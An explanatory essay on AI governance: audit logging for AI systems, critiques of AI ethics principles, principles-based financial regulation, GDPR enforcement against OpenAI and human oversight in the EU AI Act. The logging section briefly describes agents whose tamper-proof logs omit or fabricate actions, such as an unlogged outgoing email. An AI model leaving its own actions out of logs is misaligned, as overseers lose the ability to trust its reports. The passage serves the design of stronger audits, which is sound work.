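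Standards bodies are working on the gap, but may not close it. Under a draft European standard on logging, developers would use risk management to decide which events to log, according to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes an international standard in preparation that is also meant to be used with a risk management system. This approach is sensible because AI systems differ so much, but it means that two makers of similar pumps could log different things and both comply.

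Airlines must keep the last 25 hours of operating data. The draft robot standard sets no minimum period. When the storage is full, the newest record replaces the oldest. At the suggested rate of one record every two seconds, a robot with room for 400 records would keep about 13 minutes of data. It would need room for 45,000 records to keep 25 hours. The right period depends on how quickly people notice harm. They notice a plane crash at once, but may take months to notice that a pump has been giving slightly too much morphine to elderly patients.

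**Protection from alteration.** *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that most AI agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite. The draft robot standard gives every record a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. This catches accidental damage, but someone who deliberately edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

A stronger method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. If an outside party keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. But the chain can't protect an entry that was never made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose signed log passes every integrity check and shows three outgoing emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway shows four from the same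 account, so the log may be missing one.

Zhao gives a short proof of this. A log that shows only good behaviour could come from a system that behaved well throughout, or from one that did something forbidden and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so an assessor who reads nothing else can never safely conclude that the system complied. One well-documented violation is enough to fail a system, but to pass it, assessors need evidence that would have revealed a missing event, such as a second record that the system's operator does not control. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's log, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

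The hospital already has a second record for its pump, because the pharmacy writes down how much morphine it supplies. Suppose the pharmacy loaded 300 mg, the pump's log accounts for 260 mg and 20 mg remain. Nobody could tell from the log alone that 20 mg is missing. The log could be incomplete, the pump could be inaccurate or somebody could have stolen the drug.

Even a complete, tamper-proof log is useful only if someone reviews it. In his 2021 summary, Shneiderman proposes that analysts study failures and near misses, after which they "could make recommendations" about design and training. He doesn't specify who the analysts work for or whether anyone has to respond. After a serious airliner accident, the operator must remove the recorder and keep the data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, then investigates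 and makes recommendations. Falco and colleagues stress that such an investigation needs witnesses and forensic evidence as well as a black box. They noted in 2021 that robotics and human-centred AI had neither a standard black box nor an established way to investigate accidents.

It can also be unclear which company is responsible for the log. An AI product may combine chips, training data and online services from many suppliers, any of which can change from one day to the next. For systems made of several agents, the *Singapore Consensus* assigns the job of keeping records consistent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

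The table compares the two existing specifications with one that a hospital might write for the pump. The hospital's numbers are illustrative.

| Question | US airliners | Draft robot standard | A possible rule for the pain pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Up to 91 listed measurements, depending on the aircraft | Mainly the time; most other data is optional | Every squeeze of the trigger, every dose given or refused, the software's reason, and every change by staff or the manufacturer |
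| How long? | The last 25 hours of operation | Until the storage is full | Two years |
| What prevents alteration? | Operators may erase only one hour of data, the oldest, for testing | A checksum on each record | A hash chain, plus a weekly comparison with the pharmacy's records |
| Who reads it? | Accident investigators | Not specified | A hospital safety officer every month; an outside investigator after any overdose |
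| What must they do? | Preserve the data after a serious accident | Not specified | Report problems within a week; the manufacturer must answer in writing within 30 days |

Two assessors with the right-hand column and the hospital's files would usually agree on whether the pump had passed. If they had only the words "keep an audit trail", they would first have to write their own criteria. The hospital's version has drawbacks, though. It stores sensitive information about patients for two years, so the hospital would need to limit who can see it, and it takes up the time of a safety officer and a pharmacist. Passing the assessment also wouldn't show that these measures prevent overdoses.

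### The objections that Shneiderman anticipates

Shneiderman raises several objections to his own list. He did the same in his 2022 book, where each part ends with a chapter called "skeptic's corner", according to HFES's *Book Review*.

Critics of the team-level practices think innovation moves too fast for most software teams to adopt them. Shneiderman answers that companies currently release partially tested software, and that changing this would make products safer and more reliable. He also argues that audit trails pay for themselves by reducing injuries, damage and costs. Even if the total savings exceed the cost, the team that pays for an audit trail may not be the one that benefits. For example, a patient benefits greatly from avoiding an overdose, but the main effect on the manufacturer is a later launch. Shneiderman himself observes that these teams work in markets that reward speed.

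He gave a better answer in an interview with VentureBeat, saying that the effort put into safety "has to rise as the risks grow". *As AI booms, reducing risks of algorithmic systems is a must* reports that he distinguished lightweight uses of AI from consequential ones, such as hiring, and life-critical ones, such as medicine. On this view, a small company that recommends films can reasonably skip most of what a maker of pain pumps must do, though somebody would still have to decide which group each product belongs in.

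At the organisational level, sceptics expect short-term budgets and competition to make any commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". Shneiderman proposes annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, and concedes that organisations may take years to mature. The proposal is good because it asks for reports that outsiders can compare from year to year, rather than an attitude. If a company cut its safety staff by half, the next report should show it. But companies depend on the industry practices for standard measures and independent oversight, and those practices are the least complete part of the list.

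Shneiderman argues that careful regulation can speed up innovation, as he believes it did with car safety and fuel efficiency, while many industry leaders and policymakers fear that regulation would limit it. The car examples count against a blanket objection to regulation, but they don't show which AI rules would speed up innovation.

The last objection is that industry experts often dominate professional bodies and may push for weaker standards. He proposes bringing in more diverse participants and reporting openly, for example through the Partnership on AI's public database of incidents. Open reporting would make failures harder to hide, but it would not change who votes on a standard. He also worries that companies have far more money, data and computing systems than academic researchers, and suggests that industry-supported research centres could help. One of his two examples is OpenAI,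 which now sells some of the most widely used AI systems and so has a large stake in how strict the standards are.

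## Why do critics say that ethical principles cannot govern AI?

Shneiderman answers sceptics who doubt that companies will keep to his practices. Other critics reject the wider project of governing AI through ethical principles. Some think principles need supporting institutions that AI development doesn't have. Others think the principles are empty, or that they do harm by making governments less likely to pass laws.

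### The comparison with medicine

Many AI guidelines contain something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt (2019) thinks this resemblance is falsely reassuring. He argues that principles work in medicine because the profession has common aims, a long history, proven ways of putting principles into practice, and legal accountability. He expects principles to achieve less in AI development because it lacks all of these.

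Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of making the patient better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that writes loan-screening software for a bank has no such duty to the applicants, who may not know the software exists. Its main duty is to its shareholders. Hospitals have budgets too, and private companies develop many new treatments, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. That is plausible, but it means that the law provides much of the protection he credits to common goals.

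Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the United States reformed its research ethics in the 1970s after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Software engineers have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical.

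Defenders of AI guidelines reply that the field is young, and medicine did take more than a century to get this far. Mittelstadt doubts that time will be enough, because a doctor often sees the result of a bad decision, while an engineer who chooses training data may never find out whom the system harmed. Shneiderman's practice of reporting failures and near misses could help if the reports reach the engineers.

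The third difference is in the methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have worked out over many years, and rarely reason directly from a principle such as "avoid harm". Each step from a principle to a policy involves a new decision, so people who agree on "fairness" can still reject a specific requirement derived from it. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, away from commercial deadlines. Defenders of principles usually reply that they are a starting point and that the work of translating them has begun. Shneiderman's fifteen practices are a good example, but Mittelstadt asked for *proven* methods, and a practice borrowed from aviation still has to be shown to work in AI.

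The final premise is that AI developers face weaker legal and professional accountability than doctors. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise, but a member expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, can go on writing software. This premise is now more out of date than the others. The EU has a binding statute on AI, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* names California, New York and Illinois as states that have aligned on a few core elements, including published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. These duties fall on companies rather than individual engineers, but Mittelstadt wanted AI ethics to focus more on organisations and less on individual wrongdoers.

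The table sets his four conditions beside the human-centred guidelines.

| What medicine has | What the human-centred guidelines offer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and a duty to the patient | Leaders who commit to safety; hiring and training for it | A duty to put users, or the people a system judges, ahead of shareholders |
| A long professional history | Failure reports, review boards and professional bodies, which could build one up | Time, and an agreed account of what a good AI developer does |
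| Proven methods | Audit trails, workflows, testing and explainable interfaces | Evidence that these methods work for AI |
| Legal and professional accountability | A call for regulation, external audits and insurance | The power to bring any of these about, and a licence that a developer could lose |

The guidelines do most for methods and least for common aims.

Even if AI lacks all four conditions, principles may not need all of them to work. Airlines and aircraft makers also answer to shareholders, and regulators still hold them to detailed safety rules, so strong accountability might make up for weak common aims. The comparison with medicine gives a reason to expect trouble, but it cannot show which missing conditions matter most.

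Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, offers a different defence, arguing that AI ethics can borrow medicine's principles without assuming that the two professions are alike, because the principles belong to a common morality that applies to everything people do, including building AI. This is a good answer to the objection that the principles do not apply to AI developers, but Mittelstadt's worry is that developers won't act on the principles even if they do apply.

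Mittelstadt's conclusion is also milder than his reputation as a critic suggests. In his title he claims only that principles *alone* cannot guarantee ethical AI, and he recommends independent audits, clear review procedures, and licences for developers of high-risk systems such as police face recognition. Philosophers who defend principles mostly agree that regulation is needed to support them. The two sides differ mainly on how much principles add once that regulation exists.

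### Are the principles meaningless?

Munn (2022) makes a harsher attack in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless, and concludes that they have failed to reduce the harm AI does "in any meaningful sense". "Meaningless" is a complaint about testing, "isolated" about institutions and "toothless" about enforcement, so a guideline could have one of these faults without the others.

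Munn argues that ethical principles are "meaningless" because companies can define the key words to suit themselves. His best example is "sustainability", since even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. A company can decide what to build, define "fairness" or "well-being" to match, and then announce that it has complied.

Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, reached a similar view after comparing guidelines from Google, the UK government, the EU's expert group and the engineering association IEEE. They compare a demand for "robust" AI to telling a person to be good, and want every such document to include something measurable. Even careful readers can disagree about which principles a document contains. Rees and Müller record fairness as absent from the EU group's principles, while Mittelstadt lists it as one of the group's four. Readers who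 disagree about that are unlikely to agree about whether a company has followed the principle.

Defenders answer that some of the vagueness is unavoidable, and arithmetic supports them in the case of fairness. Suppose a bank's software flags loan applicants it predicts will default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. The software treats the groups alike in one respect, because in both it flags 80% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay.

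In the first group, the software flags 45 people and is wrong about 5 of them, or 11%. In the second, it flags 24 and is wrong about 8, or 33%. A flagged applicant from the second group is therefore three times as likely to have been flagged wrongly. The bank could adjust the software to make these two error rates equal, but then the first pair of percentages would differ between the groups. As long as the groups default at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no software can be fair in both ways. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to use, and the right choice may differ between loans and cancer screening.

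A guideline can address this by requiring developers to choose a measure of fairness, give their reasons and publish both. Some guidelines already break their principles into more than 70 detailed requirements, several of this kind. This is an improvement, and it answers Munn's suggestion that turning principles into practical requirements may be impossible. As with bias testing, though, assessors could more easily confirm that the bank had chosen a measure than judge whether the choice was good, and the bank could pick whichever measure made its software look fairest. Other detailed requirements are barely more specific than the principles they came from. For instance, a requirement that a company foster a culture that promotes ethical behaviour is about as hard to assess as "be ethical".

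Ratti thinks Munn has misunderstood what principles are for. People follow rules, but they weigh principles against each other. A principle resembles a clause in a constitution, which gives a general direction and leaves a community to work out standards for particular cases. Someone who complains that "respect privacy" doesn't tell an engineer what to do is expecting a principle to be as specific as a rule.

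Principles can fairly be compared to a constitution, and the comparison defends them against the charge that they are badly written rules. But countries with constitutions usually have legislatures to fill in the details and courts to settle disputes, and many AI guidelines have no equivalent of either. A company that only publishes a list of seven values cannot claim to "comply" with them, because on Ratti's account nobody complies with a principle until a community has turned it into something more definite.

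### Isolated from the people who build AI

Munn's second criticism is that principles come too late to matter, in an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics. Some of his evidence is only loosely related. He cites a survey in which 60% of experienced women in Silicon Valley reported unwanted sexual advances, but this doesn't show whether their colleagues ignore AI guidelines. Interviews by Vakkuri and others are more relevant. People at five companies developing AI all said that ethics was important but that their development work did not take it into account.

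More recent work describes the same gap. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports that developers generally understand some of the ethical implications of their work but feel pressure to put performance and innovation first. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, notes that companies have since added risk management, evaluations and incident reporting to their statements of values. It also cites scholars who warn that vague signals can replace real accountability.

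The best reply is that principles can change the culture that Munn complains about. Doctors once assumed they knew best. Respect for patients' autonomy then became a central principle of medical ethics, and doctors now expect to explain a treatment and ask for consent. A doctor who doesn't believe in the principle may just collect a signature without checking that the patient has understood. No rule can cover every conversation, so the belief matters even where a rule exists. Similarly, engineers who are used to discussing inclusion might notice that a diagnostic tool works badly for some patients, which engineers who talk only about efficiency would miss.

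Medicine changed its laws, its training and its principles over the same decades, so its history can't show how much the principles contributed. In the United States, for example, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, four years before the Belmont Report set out the ethical principles for research on human subjects. Experiments can test whether AI principles influence developers, and several researchers have run them.

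Shneiderman's human-centred guidelines are less open to this criticism than a bare list of values, because they include practices for leaders, hiring and review boards. Although these practices address company culture, Munn could fairly say that a company with a bad culture will carry them out badly.

### Toothless, and perhaps harmful

Critics say that most AI ethics guidelines lack any means of enforcement. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, keeps an inventory of these guidelines. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of the more than 160 documents in the inventory, about 6%, had practical enforcement mechanisms. It also reported that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the IEEE's guidelines, although many of their engineers were IEEE members.

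The figure is old, and it counts a start-up's web page and an international organisation's guidelines as one document each. Haas and Gießler also don't explain how they decided that a mechanism was practical. But the proportion is so low that a broader definition would probably still leave most of the guidelines without enforcement. Munn gives the example of an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects against its principles. The council would have had no power to veto a project.

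Defenders agree that guidelines can't enforce themselves but don't consider this a flaw in the guidelines, just as a speed limit isn't at fault if a town hires no police. Governments can write principles into law, and a company that publicly promises to follow a guideline may become liable if it doesn't. Some defenders also cite the CE mark, which manufacturers can put on many products after checking for themselves that they meet European standards. But the mark is a legal requirement and authorities can take products off the market, so the example shows only that self-assessment can work when the law backs it.

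Critics say that unenforced principles can do harm by giving people false reassurance. One example is "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethical statements to look responsible without changing what it does. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) attributes ethics washing to the gap between a principle and regular practice, not to the publication of principles as such. The more serious accusation, made by Mittelstadt, is that voluntary commitments give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation. Munn calls them a "dangerous distraction" because they also use up money and expertise that could go to more effective work.

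Munn assumes that the resources spent on ethics would otherwise be put to better use, but a company that disbanded its ethics team might spend the savings on advertising. His alternatives also overlap heavily with what guidelines already recommend. He wants audits, dataset documentation, clear responsibility and penalties, and he expects professional societies and insurers to help. Shneiderman had asked for most of this two years earlier.

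Floridi makes the most developed recent version of the political argument in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. He is a philosopher who advised or joined several of the technology industry's attempts to regulate itself, including the Google council of 2019, and he regrets that none really changed how company leaders behaved. He doesn't oppose all voluntary principles, but he distinguishes "iterative" ones, which prepare the way for binding law, from "substitutive" ones, which replace it. Governments signed declarations on AI at Bletchley in 2023, then at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and he considers all four substitutive. He argues that each time leaders call a declaration historic and nothing follows, people have less reason to take the next one seriously.

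He thinks this leaves people worse off than having no declarations. The public sees the activity and reasonably assumes that somebody is in charge. Campaigners know that nobody is, but they spend their limited time on drafting committees, and politicians can answer their demands for law by saying that work is under way.

Floridi offers four signs that a document is iterative:

- it has an expiry date or a procedure for review
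- it describes itself as preparation for binding rules, with a timetable
- it gives specific duties to identifiable actors
- it sets up monitoring or reporting

A document with none of the four features is "almost certainly substitutive". By this test, the human-centred guidelines do fairly well on duties and reporting. They call for regulation but set no timetable for it and no date for review.

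Some of Floridi's evidence is weak. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful method to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, as a scandal in a country that had adopted AI ethics principles. But the scheme had been running for years when Australia published those principles in 2019, so they can't be why people accepted it. He also cites SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights, which also consists largely of broad principles but is legally binding.

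### Do voluntary principles reduce the pressure for law?

To support the charge, researchers would need to show that learning about voluntary principles makes people want less regulation, and that legislators then pass less of it. There is good experimental evidence for the first step, but it comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the same holds for AI, support for regulation could fall most if all developers sign the same guidelines.

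Critics such as Munn may be weakening the reassurance they warn about. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, an experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, accusing companies of greenwashing lowered people's belief that self-regulation works.

Evidence on AI is less direct. Most people are not content with voluntary principles, which suggests that such principles have not lulled the public. In a June 2026 poll, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute campaigns for AI safety, so the poll calls for some caution, but academic work supports the same conclusion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred AI to be governed by public rather than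 private authorities. The exceptions were Brazil, where they slightly favoured self-regulation by technology companies, and India and South Africa, where they had no clear preference.

These results make it hard to believe that principles have removed the demand for law, but they do not rule out that principles have reduced it. An experiment like Malhotra and colleagues' could test this by showing a random half of the participants an AI company's principles before asking everyone how much regulation they wanted.

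The record of legislation is just as ambiguous. Floridi says that his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. He accepts that the expert group's voluntary guidelines fed into a statute in Europe, but doubts that the international system can repeat this without a dominant regulator. In the United States, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that follows state laws up to June 2026, found that modest bills mirroring industry practice had passed while the most demanding ones had failed. Voluntary practice may have given legislators a workable model without which they would have passed no laws, or it may have kept them from passing stricter ones. Both explanations fit the outcome, so choosing between them would take evidence about why particular bills failed.

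### Which charges can argument settle?

The critics are right on their two conceptual points, that a word like "fair" does not specify a single requirement, as the loan example shows, and that a document cannot enforce itself. The defenders are also right on their main point, which is conceptual too, that principles guide how rules are made and were never meant to replace them. None of these points settles whether a particular guideline is useless.

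Several questions in this debate are empirical, including whether assessors would agree about a more detailed requirement, whether a body with real powers can enforce a broad one, whether principles change how developers think, whether AI needs all of the institutions medicine has, and whether voluntary commitments delay legislation. "Useless" and "harmful" are also claims about effects, but Munn and Floridi support them mostly with argument and examples. Defenders who say that principles improve a profession's culture need to show evidence of effects too. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* finds little sign that guidelines have changed how companies design AI, but this counts against guidelines only to the extent that researchers have looked where they would have found an effect if there were one.

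## Can a broad principle be legally binding?

One answer to the criticism that AI principles can't be enforced is to write them into law. Their broad wording need not make them unenforceable, because governments enforce vague laws all the time. Surgeons and builders owe other people "reasonable care", and courts make them pay damages when they fall short. British banks must treat their customers "fairly", and a regulator can fine them if they don't. A vague law needs somebody with the authority to decide what it requires. Those decisions take time and money, and they often come after the harm.

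### The costs of deciding early or late

A rule takes a lot of work to write, because a lawmaker has to study the problem, choose a number and defend it. A principle takes less work to write but more to use, because everyone it covers has to predict what a judge will decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the judge then has to work out an answer from the facts. Kaplow therefore argues that the choice between them depends heavily on how often the same question will come up.

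Suppose a rule about loan-screening software costs €1 million to write and €1,000 to apply to each case, while a principle costs €100,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule costs €900,000 more at the start but saves €9,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 100 cases. If the technology changes so fast that the regulator must rewrite the rule after every 50 cases, the principle remains cheaper. This is a reasonable argument for starting with principles in a new field and replacing them with rules once the same disputes recur.

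Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out how it applies to what they plan to do. A cruder rule that everyone understands beforehand may therefore change behavior more than a principle that judges would apply perfectly in hindsight.

He treats when a law's content is decided and how detailed it is as separate questions. Simple rules are mainly to blame for the frequent complaint that rules catch harmless behaviour and miss harmful behaviour. A town could set one speed limit for dry days, another for fog and a third for school hours. It would still set the limits in advance, and they would fit the danger better than a single limit, though drivers would have more to learn.

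Principles also become more definite with use. Once a court has held that driving at 60 km/h on a foggy street was careless, later drivers have something close to a rule to follow.

### When does principles-based regulation work?

The fullest account of whether a broad principle can be legally binding comes from financial regulation. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which was then relying more on broad principles and less on detailed rules. The paper distinguishes between having principles in the rulebook and regulating in a principles-based way, and a regulator can do either without the other. In British Columbia, for example, legislators passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 but never brought it into force, and the regulator adopted the approach anyway under the old rules.

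Black thinks the full version can work if several conditions hold:

- the regulator and the firms deal with each other closely and trust each other
- firms want to do more than the minimum
- the regulator explains clearly what results it wants
- firms can predict how it will enforce the principles
- people do not rush to litigation

Many of the ways principles-based regulation can fail come from firms' reasonable efforts to protect themselves. A firm that isn't sure what "fair" means may copy its competitors. When the FSA told firms to show that they treated customers fairly, consultants sold them similar compliance systems, and Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" to buy the latest and most expensive ones. A principle meant to let each firm find its own solution can therefore lead firms to produce similar paperwork.

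Regulators also develop unwritten rules. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, did not specify how many shares a company had to offer to the public, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%. Regular advisers knew this, but a newcomer would not have learned it from the rules.

Principles are hard to enforce well. If the regulator never punishes breaches, firms stop taking the principles seriously, and if it punishes breaches harshly, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves. Principles also make inspectors' work harder. An inspector can settle an argument by citing a rule that requires fire doors of a certain size, but a manager can dispute the meaning of "a safe system of work" for hours.

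Firms may also decide whether to risk a breach by weighing the potential profit against the chance that the regulator will disagree with their reading of a principle. Black worries that this could erode the ethical judgement that principles are supposed to encourage. Compliance staff may lack the standing to object. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle.

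Trust is the most awkward condition, because Black expects principles-based regulation to need it from the start but also to help create it. The relationship between AI companies and their regulators is new, which is a reason to expect early difficulties.

Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, describes the reputation of principles-based regulation as having taken "a severe battering" in the financial crisis, during which the bank Northern Rock collapsed under the FSA's supervision. But she adds that detailed rules "did not fare much better". Many of the problems she identifies affect both, since a weak regulator can fail to enforce a precise rule as easily as a broad principle.

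### Fair treatment in British finance

The FSA's eleven Principles for Businesses were legally binding rules, though each was only a sentence or so long. One required a firm to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly", and another required communications to be clear, fair and not misleading. If a firm broke a principle, the FSA could publicly censure it, fine it, or ask a court to order the firm to stop or to repay its gains.

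Banks tested the limits of this system in a dispute over payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower cannot work. Tens of thousands of customers complained that firms had mis-sold it to them. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, upheld 89% of the complaints it received about the product in the year to March 2009. This suggests a serious problem, but it doesn't measure the share of all policies that firms mis-sold, because people who complain are not a random sample.

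In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to handle these complaints and listed common failings in past sales. It based some of these failings on the Principles as well as on its detailed rules for selling insurance. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in the High Court and lost (*R (British Bankers Association) v Financial Services Authority*, 2011).

The banks made two main arguments about the Principles. The first was that because customers could not sue for breach of a Principle, a breach could not be grounds for compensation either. The second was that once the FSA had written detailed rules on selling insurance, it could not use the Principles to add further duties.

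The judge, Mr Justice Ouseley, rejected both. He held that the FSA could punish breaches whether or not customers could sue. The ombudsman had to decide complaints by what was "fair and reasonable", could take the Principles into account, and could award a customer up to £100,000. He described the Principles as "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", so a firm had to comply with both.

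This made a difference to what customers should be told about refunds. Some customers paid for several years' cover in a single premium, and got back less than a proportionate share if they ended the policy early. The detailed rules required a written summary of the policy and required the salesperson to say that it was important to read it, but did not cover what else the salesperson should say. The FSA's list of common failings included not mentioning the refund terms in a spoken sale when they were likely to matter to the customer. The judge accepted that this went beyond the detailed rules and held that it was lawful.

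The FSA gave a starker example of why the Principles were needed. No specific rule stopped a salesperson from knowingly selling a policy to someone who could never claim on it. Regulators could add a rule against this, but sellers would find other gaps, and the industry had not wanted a rulebook that covered everything.

The banks nevertheless had a fair complaint, because a firm could follow every detailed rule and still have to pay. The judgment gives firms some protection. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a specific rule, for example by requiring something that the rule forbade. It also had to prove that a firm was at fault before finding a breach. An ombudsman who ruled against a firm that had complied with the relevant detailed rules would have to explain why. Firms also had some warning, because the FSA's handbook had long stated that its detailed rules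 did not cover everything the Principles required.

Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011), a summary by a barristers' chambers, put the estimated cost to the industry of the FSA's measures at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. The banks accepted the judgment, and the FSA told them to proceed with handling the complaints and paying redress. The principles therefore had serious financial consequences for firms and gave customers a way to get their money back. But they had applied to insurance sales since 2005 and had not prevented the widespread mis-selling.

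The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, still relies on principles. On 31 July 2023 it introduced the Consumer Duty, built on a twelfth Principle: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." This is at least as broad as "treat them fairly", but the regulator added more specific provisions. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. Further rules and lengthy guidance cover products, price, customer understanding and customer support.

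Firms must also monitor the results their customers get, and their boards must review the findings at least once a year. A bank that sends out a clear leaflet now also needs evidence that customers understood it. The Duty therefore requires firms to measure outcomes as well as processes. As with the older Principles, the regulator can punish a breach but customers cannot sue over one.

### The principles in European data-protection law

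The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 5 sets out its principles. Organisations must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect it for specific purposes, use no more than they need, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. They must also be able to demonstrate that they comply, a requirement known as accountability.

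Article 5 of the GDPR uses words like "fairly", which are as open to interpretation as anything in an AI ethics guideline, but breaches of it fall in the higher of the law's two tiers of fines. Under Article 83(5), an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The maximum is half that for many narrower duties, such as reporting a data breach within 72 hours.

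Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used Article 5 against OpenAI in November 2024. It fined the company €15 million over ChatGPT and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before the training began. This charge was based on the accountability principle and Article 6, which lists the permitted legal bases. The Garante also found the privacy policy deficient under the transparency principle and two articles on the information that people must receive. The remaining charges concerned age checks, an unreported data breach in March 2023 and an earlier order to run an information campaign.

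Accountability makes a broad principle easier to enforce. The Garante could ask OpenAI to show that it had identified a legal basis for the training, and did not have to prove that none could exist. The FSA, by contrast, had to prove that a firm was at fault. An assessor can also check whether a company has identified a legal basis much more easily than check for "fairness".

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

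The problem was jurisdiction under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which makes a company that handles data across borders answer mainly to the authority in the EU country where it is established. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

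The Garante had transferred the violations it considered continuing and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this distinction, partly because it is often unclear whether a violation has ended and because an authority would have to examine the merits of a case to find out whether it had the power to examine them. The court preferred a clear test based on dates, under which an authority keeps a case only if it reaches a final decision before the company's establishment changes. It relied heavily on an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The opinion is not binding law, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide.

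This dispute is a small example of the conflict between rules and principles, and critics think the court's clear rule goes too far. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If so, no authority could punish that conduct. The commentary also uses the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Because DeepSeek has no EU establishment, a dozen European authorities are investigating it. If it set one up and had it recognised a month before an authority was due to fine it, that fine and all the others in preparation could be blocked.

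Other lawyers are less worried. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the same allegations. The Board's opinion provides for pending cases to move to the new lead authority, but the Rome court did not explain what would give that authority power over earlier conduct. A decision by the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

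The annulment is therefore poor evidence that Article 5 is too vague to enforce. OpenAI's complaint about a lack of legal certainty concerned the earlier order to run an information campaign, and the court did not address it. The case also doesn't show that the Garante's reading of Article 5 would have survived. The annulment did some damage to the process that gives principles specific meaning, because a decision explaining how Article 5 applies to training a language model no longer stands. The Garante had removed the decision from its website before the judgment, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

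The authority has continued to act against AI companies, fining the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000 for violations in its handling of data, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

### Human oversight, from guideline to statute

The EU AI Act is an attempt to do for AI what the GDPR did for privacy. "Human agency and oversight", one of the seven requirements in the expert group's 2019 guidelines, has moved through several stages towards something an assessor could check. Software that ranks job applicants is a good example because the Act treats it as high-risk.

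| Stage | What it asks for | What an assessor of hiring software could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group's guidelines | Human agency and oversight | Very little without inventing a test |
| Recital 27 of the Act | AI that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control | Still little; a recital helps courts to interpret the law but creates no duty |
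| Article 14 | Design that lets people understand, question, override and stop the system | Whether the controls exist, but not always whether they are good enough |
| Harmonised standard | Technical ways of meeting Article 14 | Possibly whether the oversight is sufficient, if the standard is specific |

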